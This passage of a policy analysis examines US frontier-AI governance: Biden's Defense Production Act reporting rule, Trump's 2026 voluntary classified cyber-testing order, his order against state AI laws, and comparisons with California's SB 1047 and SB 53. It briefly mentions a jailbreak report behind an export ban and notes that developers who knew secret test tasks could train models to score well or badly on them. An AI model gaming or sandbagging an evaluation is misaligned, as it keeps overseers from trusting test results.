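On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline and before there was a new regulation, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

A company would notify the Bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. A company planning to start such a run on September 1, for example, would have to include it in its April 15 notice. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have to answer them within 30 days and any follow-up questions within seven. The company would not need the Bureau's approval to start the run.

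The questions had to cover the order's three subjects but "may not be limited to" them. The proposal added a fourth subject, which included any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". An official could have used this wording to ask about almost any part of a developer's work.

The proposal was more precise about computing power than the state laws are. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and measured a cluster's computing power without counting gains from sparsity. It dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data centre, but required faster connections between them. The Bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

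The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reports. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. The reports would therefore have taken a large developer little work to prepare, although the information in them could have been very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government.

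The public had until October 11, 2024, to comment. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded from the comments that a court challenge was unlikely and that the requirements would remain unless the next administration repealed them. The Bureau had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Trump issued a second order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

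Congress did not have to vote to create the reporting system or to end it. Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could start a similar system as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

### Does the Defense Production Act support such reporting?

Biden relied on section 705 of the Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code). It lets the president require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress added in 2003 that this power covers collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

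The main objections came at a March 2024 hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired it, called the use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the Act lets the government promote production but not regulate a new technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes emerging technologies, gave three reasons why the Act did not authorise section 4.2:

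1. American companies already led the world in AI, so there was no threat to the supply.
2. Reports would not produce any more of it.
3. The Act does not let a president act ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 AI bills.

Chilson's first two reasons would be strong against an order telling companies what to make. They are weaker against section 705, because the government can study an industry's capabilities without first showing a shortage, and the study might find ample supply. The Bureau already used the Act to survey other industries about their finances, technology and supply chains.

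In its proposal, the Bureau tried to connect each kind of report to defence. It said the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models because makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were adopting AI. The government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military equipment, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces depended on. The Bureau also wanted to know whether adversaries could use the models to develop weapons. This purpose has less to do with supply, but the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection.

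Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, made a more detailed case against the order. Mehra conceded that section 705 is broad, but argued that any report must serve the Act's purpose of ensuring the supply of goods and services for national defence. Presidents had usually invoked the Act for tangible needs such as minerals, weapons and vaccines. In Mehra's view, Biden's order rested instead on general worries about ethics, bias and fraud.

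Those worries appear in the order mostly in its opening statements of purpose. Section 4.2 itself gives a narrower reason, the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Mehra also thought that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Much of the information required by section 4.2 was of that kind, so a new order with a better explanation could probably have kept most of the section. One of Mehra's own proposals, making developers train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, was much more intrusive than requiring a quarterly report.

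Mehra also raised the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. The economic part of this argument is weak, because even at $200 an hour, the Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry $1 million a year. The political part is stronger, because Congress was debating whether to regulate AI at all.

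At the hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution defended the order partly by arguing that Congress had failed to act. Congress's inaction may explain why Biden acted, but it doesn't give a president legal authority. The text of section 705 is a better defence, and it probably supports questions about training, security and dangerous capabilities. It gives less support to the Bureau's fourth subject, anything that concerns national security. The Act requires officials to define an inquiry's scope and purpose before they use this power, and a request that broad barely defines either.

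Mace raised another objection, asking whether the department could protect developers' most valuable information, given that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account in 2023. The Act makes it a crime to disclose confidential reports without authorisation, but that would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

### The order compared with SB 1047

| Question | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 as vetoed |
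|---|---|---|
| Who can change what is covered? | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting four other officials | The Government Operations Agency for compute thresholds, with the Board's approval; only the legislature for the dollar floors |
| Who can add to the duties? | Commerce, by asking further questions | The agency, through guidance that developers had to consider and binding rules for auditors |
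| How open are the definitions of harm? | A "serious risk" to security, the economy, public health or safety, with no minimum | Three listed harms, plus other grave harms of comparable severity |
| When can officials go to court, and for what? | To compel a report or prosecute a wilful refusal | For an injunction against any violation, or for fines after harm or in the face of imminent risk |
| What procedure and review bind them? | Consultation, public comment on the proposed rule, and the Act's own limits on inquiries | Board approval, stated criteria for thresholds, and court review |

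The Commerce Secretary had more freedom over scope than any official under SB 1047. Lowering the general threshold to 10^25 operations would have covered models that cost about $14 million to train, at $2 per chip-hour, whereas California's agency could not have covered a new model that cost less than $100 million. The order did not require the Secretary to consider any particular evidence, and the officials the Secretary had to consult could not veto a change. The definition of a dual-use foundation model set an outer limit, but its phrase "serious risk" was vague, and the president could rewrite the definition at any time.

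The order, however, constrained covered companies far less than SB 1047 would have. A developer could have reported alarming test results, released the model the next day, and still complied fully with the order. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop that release as unreasonably risky.

The federal government could also have obtained an injunction, but only to enforce the reporting duty. Under the Defense Production Act, a court must grant an order if the president shows that someone has violated the Act or is about to. Releasing a dangerous model did not violate the Act, so a judge could have ordered a company to send its test results but not to withdraw the model.

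The penalties also differed. Wilfully refusing to report is a crime under the Act, punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. SB 1047 as vetoed had no criminal penalties for developers, but its fines could have reached about $14 million for a first violation in the earlier example.

Developers' reports to the Commerce Department were confidential, so the public would have found it hard to tell whether the department was asking sensible questions or singling out one company. SB 1047 would have made developers publish redacted safety frameworks and audit reports, which outsiders could have used to judge both the companies and the attorney general.

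### Did the state bill give officials more power?

Some participants in the 2024 debate claimed that state bills gave officials more power over developers than the federal order did. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) favoured state action but gave this claim some support, calling the order "sweeping but largely non-binding" and noting that the executive branch has limited regulatory powers. That description fits the order as a whole, most of which instructed federal agencies, but not section 4.2, which led to a compulsory survey within three months.

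The claim is right about what officials could do to a covered developer, which matters most to a company with a model ready for release. But it is wrong about who could be covered, because the Commerce Secretary had more freedom to decide that. SB 1047's fixed dollar floors would have better protected a small laboratory that wanted to avoid being covered at all.

The claim also depends on comparing the bill with the order alone, since federal officials had stronger powers under other laws and other parts of the Act. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Biden used only the information-gathering power in Title VII. Title I lets a president force companies to put defence contracts first and, on a broad reading, to accept new ones. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act, probably Title I, against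 Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Chilson warned in 2024 that Biden's reading of the Act offered "no limiting principle". Hegseth's threat gives that warning some support because, as Rozenshtein noted, Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not apply to AI at all. But the power to require reports does not include the power to compel contracts, and a court would have to examine Title I separately. Federal officials also had export controls. Commerce used them in June 2026 to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newly released model Fable 5, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

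## Trump's June 2026 executive order: voluntary testing with a classified definition

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It invites developers to submit their models for government testing before release, but they may decline. Unlike Biden's order, it does not require them to report on their models. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers.

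### Section 3 step by step

Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns cyber defence. The order tells agencies to protect their own systems and sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 deals with AI developers. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency) and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to create a test and a framework for using it.

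The test is a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The order also requires a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the NSA's director sets after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order doesn't specify who applies the threshold to a particular model. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a company learns about its own result.

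Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on September 1 and to the public two weeks later, the government could have it from August 2, about six weeks before the public. The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves officials and developers to write them. It also doesn't specify whether officials receive the model's weights or only use the model through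 the company's servers. The sequence of government, partners and then public makes little sense for an open-weight model that its developer plans to publish for everyone at once.

The order does not let officials veto a model's release. A company could release its model on schedule even if the NSA found it better at hacking than any other model the agency had tested. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

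A capability test can identify the small but dangerous models that worried Newsom. It requires a finished model, which is usually a drawback but matters less shortly before release. However, the order covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

Officials have good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and criminals could use tasks based on unfixed software flaws. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify, because officials could describe it in general terms without revealing the tasks. For example, they could describe it as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help.

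### Ninety days, thirty days and the Commerce Department's agreements

Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 with technology executives present, but he cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the requested access period in the earlier draft was 90 days. In the example above, a 90-day period would have begun on June 3.

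The order otherwise changed little. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. The shorter period makes taking part less burdensome, but it did not settle who sets the threshold or whether outsiders can see it.

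The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, already evaluated models before release on a voluntary basis. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part since 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). The institute argued that developers could share their most capable models with CAISI a few weeks before release, without new legislation or legal authority. It warned that any regulatory "choke point" would become a political tool for a later administration.

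The June order kept testing voluntary but gave the main decision to an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the bodies to be consulted. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies implement the order. Outsiders therefore lost one of their few ways to judge whether the government tested models competently.

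### From the Fable ban to an unpublished framework

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version of it that Anthropic had just released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the public lost access altogether as a result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way to get a model past its safeguards). Officials did not rely on any formal test or agreed threshold. By December a newer version, Fable 5.2, was on public sale.

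OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a public launch, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed the limited release to pressure from the administration. On July 8, before the framework existed, the administration cleared a broad launch, so the request delayed the public release by at least 12 days.

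In early July the government was still negotiating release standards with AI companies, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). A White House official announced on August 3 that the framework had met its deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day, officials went through it with selected companies.

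The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework, a separate document that sets the terms on which companies hand over their models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House intended to show the framework only to participating companies. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

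Outsiders therefore cannot say with confidence which companies have joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft attended the August 4 meetings, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor had also named Google and Meta among the companies due for a briefing, and Axios reported that Nvidia staff took part. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything. However, several of these companies already had testing agreements with CAISI, and Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations under way.

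At a White House summit on September 29, Trump signed another executive order and a separate agreement with six companies. The September order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new name does not change which models the June order covers, because that depends on the NSA's threshold. A broad definition could matter more if a later order or statute relied on it.

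The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has more to do with safety. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained, they agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking;
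- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirement. However, if a signatory wrote the accord's controls into its published safety framework and then ignored them, California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53.

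### How voluntary is it?

An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the June order adds no legal power because it invokes no specific statute, and a president cannot require permits for AI models without one. The article predicts that courts would immediately block any agency that tried to impose such a requirement. The order's text supports this view, since a developer that ignores section 3 breaks no law and owes no fine.

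Critics on the left and right answer that companies cannot safely refuse to take part. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Conner argues this more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the steps together do, because officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who can have it early and when the public can have it.

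The Fable ban is weaker evidence for this than critics suggest. Commerce could not have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join the framework, because the framework was still seven weeks from completion and Anthropic had taken part in voluntary testing for two years. Commerce acted under export control law, which it could have used even if Trump had never signed the June order. The ban conflicts with the policy behind section 3(c), and Conner calls it a "stark contradiction" of that clause, but the clause provides only that section 3 itself authorises no licensing.

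GPT-5.6 is better evidence. OpenAI said publicly that it wanted a wider release, but it waited, at the government's request, until the government agreed. Nobody outside the discussions can prove that it complied out of fear, since it may have thought the officials had a point. But its main competitor had lost a product two weeks earlier, and OpenAI would have been reckless to ignore that.

Government contracts also put pressure on developers to accept testing, although the order does not make it a condition of federal work. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, an important customer, and the order encourages agencies to use covered models. In a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the department has been fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk", which can cause a company to lose military business. The dispute is not about testing, but it gives other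 developers reason to wonder what they might lose by refusing it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". Another firm, Skadden, suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and noted that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

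A company that felt coerced would struggle to find a government action it could challenge in court. Federal courts normally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences, under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Because the scheme is voluntary, designating a model as a covered frontier model has no legal consequences for its developer, which helps to shield the scheme from review. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

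The export controls did have legal consequences, but their legal basis looks doubtful. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the regulations are a strained fit for Fable. The answers a foreign user might get do not exist until the user asks, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access alone is not a release. The Bureau could have put the model on its control list, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

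Even a good legal argument might not have helped Anthropic quickly. Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies, so a company challenging one has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Months of lost sales could cost more than complying with the request that preceded the ban. Just Security's confidence in the courts is only partly reassuring, because judges can strike down a permit requirement but rarely get to rule on a request made by phone that a company decides to obey.

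Testing is voluntary under the order's text, but the largest developers are less free to refuse than that suggests. They sell to foreign customers and to the government, so officials have several ways to hurt them. Officials already had this leverage, but the order gives them a regular occasion to use it, because they can now see which companies submit their models for testing.

A regular process might also be fairer than what preceded it. If officials had tested Fable 5 against a settled threshold before its release, Anthropic's customers might never have lost a product they were already using. But the process is fairer only if officials apply the same threshold to everyone, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether they do. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies involved, the trusted partners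 or the reasoning behind any result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise objected to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

### Trusted partners and smaller developers

Officials choose the trusted partners, so they can offer companies a benefit as well as apply pressure. A security company that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can find flaws in its clients' systems first. A developer that knows the framework's terms can plan a launch around them, while a smaller one that officials did not invite must decide whether to opt in without having read the rules. Nolan (2026) reported that critics warn Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

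Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. The order's wording makes that choice hard to defend, since partners are supposed to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. But the Democrats might never learn of it, and the order would give them no right to sue if they did. Subtler favouritism, such as choosing one cybersecurity firm over an equally qualified competitor, would be much harder to detect.

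Publishing the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them would reveal nothing about how to hack a computer. Conner also wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Some pending bills attempt this.

### The order compared with SB 53

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change what is covered? | The NSA's director, by moving a classified threshold after consulting other officials | Only the legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
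| Who can add to the duties? | The order imposes none; officials can revise the unpublished framework's terms | Only the legislature |
| How open are the definitions of harm? | No definition of harm; "advanced cyber capabilities", as a classified test measures them | A minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and three listed kinds of conduct |
| When can officials go to court, and for what? | Not under section 3, though other laws remain available | The attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation, without waiting for harm |
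| What procedure and review bind them? | Consultation inside the government; no public notice, published reasons or appeal | A court decides on penalties; the statute lists criteria for recommendations |

A developer can tell from SB 53's text, before training begins, whether the law will apply. The startup in the earlier example, which fine-tuned someone else's open model, can see that it is not a frontier developer under that law. But if the fine-tuning made the model very good at hacking, the startup might have a covered frontier model under the federal order. The reliable way to find out is to ask the government, and asking tells officials that the model exists.

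SB 53 is binding on the companies it covers, but it gives officials only documents, not access to models, and no say over release dates. The federal order is voluntary, yet it can give officials access to a model weeks before the public gets it. The federal order may still affect a developer more. Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual sales and expects a new model to raise them by 10 percent. A 12-day delay, as with GPT-5.6, would cost it about $33 million in sales, while the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

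Federal testers can examine a model directly and may discover dangers that its developer missed, whereas California depends largely on what the developer reports. But the public may not learn what federal testers find, because SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. If the NSA found that a model could hack into power stations, the developer might have to omit that finding from the risk summary it publishes in California, and readers would see only the results of the company's own tests.

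## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, six months before the testing order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It targets state governments rather than developers and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI. Until Congress passes one, the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, list the most burdensome ones, and withhold money from the states that have them.

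### Why the order cannot preempt a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but it does not list executive orders. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to an international court's judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president the power to issue such a directive.

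Congress can preempt state law by saying so expressly, by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law, or by passing a statute that conflicts with state law. A conflict exists if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency.

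Congress has passed no frontier safety law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after Trump signed the order. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order.

### What the order directs each agency to do

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. Creating the task force gave the department no new legal power, since it already represents the United States in court. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations. It also allows a challenge to any law that is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", which, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, covers any other legal theory the department can devise. The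 department can therefore choose its targets almost freely, but the courts decide whether its challenges succeed.

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. It cites a statute that sets out the department's role in telecommunications and information policy. That statute is adequate authority for writing a report, which does not by itself change anyone's legal rights.

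The order does not define "onerous". It only requires the Secretary to identify laws that conflict with a one-sentence policy, which is to "sustain and enhance" American AI dominance through a minimally burdensome framework. The Secretary's list must at least include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The text would allow an official who disliked SB 53 to call its publication duties onerous, and would allow another to leave the law off the list because it covers only a few large companies and lets them write their own safety frameworks.

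The order exempts child safety laws and some other categories of state law from the legislation the White House was to propose to Congress. These exemptions do not apply to the Commerce list or the Task Force's lawsuits, and they do not mention catastrophic risk.

### Money as leverage

A state on the Commerce list could lose money from Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme. The order directs Commerce to make listed states ineligible for the programme's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after paying to connect homes. According to *New BEAD*, a post on the telecommunications blog POTs and PANs, that remainder had grown to more than $20 billion. Split equally among 50 states, $20 billion would be $400 million each, though actual shares vary widely.

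The order relies on the clauses of the broadband statute that govern how Commerce approves states' plans and how states may spend the money. According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, the implicit theory is that officials may consider a state's AI policy when they decide whether its proposed spending is in the public interest.

Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but the conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because young drinkers were a danger on the roads. The order requires the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* reported this as an apparent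 attempt to connect the order's condition to the purpose of the broadband money.

The frontier laws have little connection to broadband funding. Requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework, for example, does not make it harder to lay cable in rural California. Congress also wrote no AI condition into the broadband statute, whereas it had written the drinking age into the highway law. A state that sued over lost funds would have a strong case. But Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, told the telecommunications news site Fierce Network that while states would probably press Washington to define "onerous", some might choose not to fight so that they could receive the funds sooner.

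A second funding clause covers every federal agency's discretionary grants. Agencies must consider whether they can make these grants conditional on a state either not enacting a conflicting AI law or signing a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the grant. A state that signed such an agreement for a five-year grant would stop enforcing its law for five years, even if no court had found the law invalid. The statute authorizing each grant determines whether the agency may impose these conditions.

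### The communications and trade commissions

Within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must begin formally considering a national standard for what developers report and disclose about their AI models. Such a standard would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order is the most directly relevant to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, because those laws consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties.

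The order cites no statute that authorizes the FCC to preempt state AI laws. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, which does not include training a model. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it power over the subject. The FCC would have to argue that its authority over networks extends to the safety testing of software that people reach through them, and a court would probably reject that argument.

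The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has firmer authority over a narrower subject. The order required it to issue a policy statement within 90 days on how the federal statutory ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models, including when the ban preempts state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. A policy statement does not bind courts, and this preemption argument has little application to the frontier laws because none of them requires a model to give a false answer.

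The five questions apply a little differently here, because the order's targets are states:

| Question | Executive Order 14365 |
|---|---|
| Who can change what is covered? | The Commerce Secretary, by deciding which state laws are onerous |
| Who can add to the duties? | Grant-making agencies, through funding conditions |
| How open are the definitions of harm? | "Onerous" has no definition beyond conflict with a one-sentence policy |
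| When can officials go to court, and for what? | The Justice Department may sue a state to have its law declared invalid and stop its enforcement |
| What procedure and review bind them? | Consultation with White House advisers; no public comment on the list; courts decide lawsuits and can review funding conditions |

### Colorado first

The Justice Department first challenged the only state law that the order names, Colorado's SB 24-205. The law requires companies that develop or use AI for decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care to take steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to stop the law before it took effect on June 30, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). It argued, among other things, that an AI model is a form of protected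 expression (LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026)).

On April 24 the government filed its own complaint in the case, asking the court to declare the law invalid and block its enforcement, as PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reported. The Justice Department alleged that the law violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it forces companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, such as races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

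Equal protection is not one of the two theories the order names, so the department was already using the order's catch-all. Colorado had not yet answered xAI's allegations in late April, when the Miami Herald (2026) reported that legislators would soon introduce reforms to the law. The equal protection theory does not apply to the frontier laws, which have no rules about race, sex or unequal outcomes.

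The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, but the Colorado case shows that the department is willing to act before a law takes effect.

Commerce had still not published its list in May, two months after the deadline, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), so it had listed none of the three frontier laws by then. The delay also held up other parts of the order, because the FCC's 90 days run from the list's publication and the broadband condition applies to states whose laws appear on it. S&P Global reported that two members of Congress, Evans and Langworthy, had written a letter naming the RAISE Act as a further target because it made New York a "de facto national regulator", but the letter has no legal effect.

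The threat of federal action has not stopped states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month. The order may still have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills, which would be much harder to detect.

### Could the government defeat the frontier laws in court?

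The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that this limits the states even where Congress has not acted. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it also may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits.

The government argues that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state ends up regulating everyone. The White House's March 2026 proposal to Congress called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

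In response, states can cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and almost all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects in other states. The frontier laws apply equally to local and out-of-state developers, and California and New York are regulating products that their own residents use.

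The government would also have difficulty proving that the burdens are clearly excessive. In the earlier example, New York charged a large developer $1.5 million a year. If the RAISE Act reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 0.15 percentage points, that reduction alone would be worth more than the fee, but nobody can measure such a small change.

The government's case would be stronger if state rules conflicted. At present, a company can meet both California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting to both states within 72 hours. Illinois also requires an audit, which the other states do not forbid. The burden grows as more states legislate, but a court would be much more concerned if one state required something that another prohibited.

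The theory that federal regulations already preempt these laws has an obvious weakness because hardly any such regulations exist. Biden's Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that might have supported an argument about overlapping duties, but the department never adopted it. The June 2026 testing framework is voluntary, so a company can comply with state law without violating the framework.

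The First Amendment threatens the frontier laws more seriously because it can limit compelled disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought the requirement forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. The government could argue that a developer's assessment of its own model's catastrophic risk is also an opinion.

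California could reply that test results and security measures are facts about a product, that companies choose most of what goes in their frameworks, and that the large developers published similar documents voluntarily before SB 53. This argument is strongest for incident reports, which are factual and confidential, and weaker for the public summaries of risk assessments, which necessarily include some judgement about the future. If a court struck down the summary requirement, a state could still ask it to leave the rest of the statute in force.

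### The House draft and a three-year pause

Congress could preempt state AI laws by statute, which the president cannot do by executive order. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, but not laws on how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

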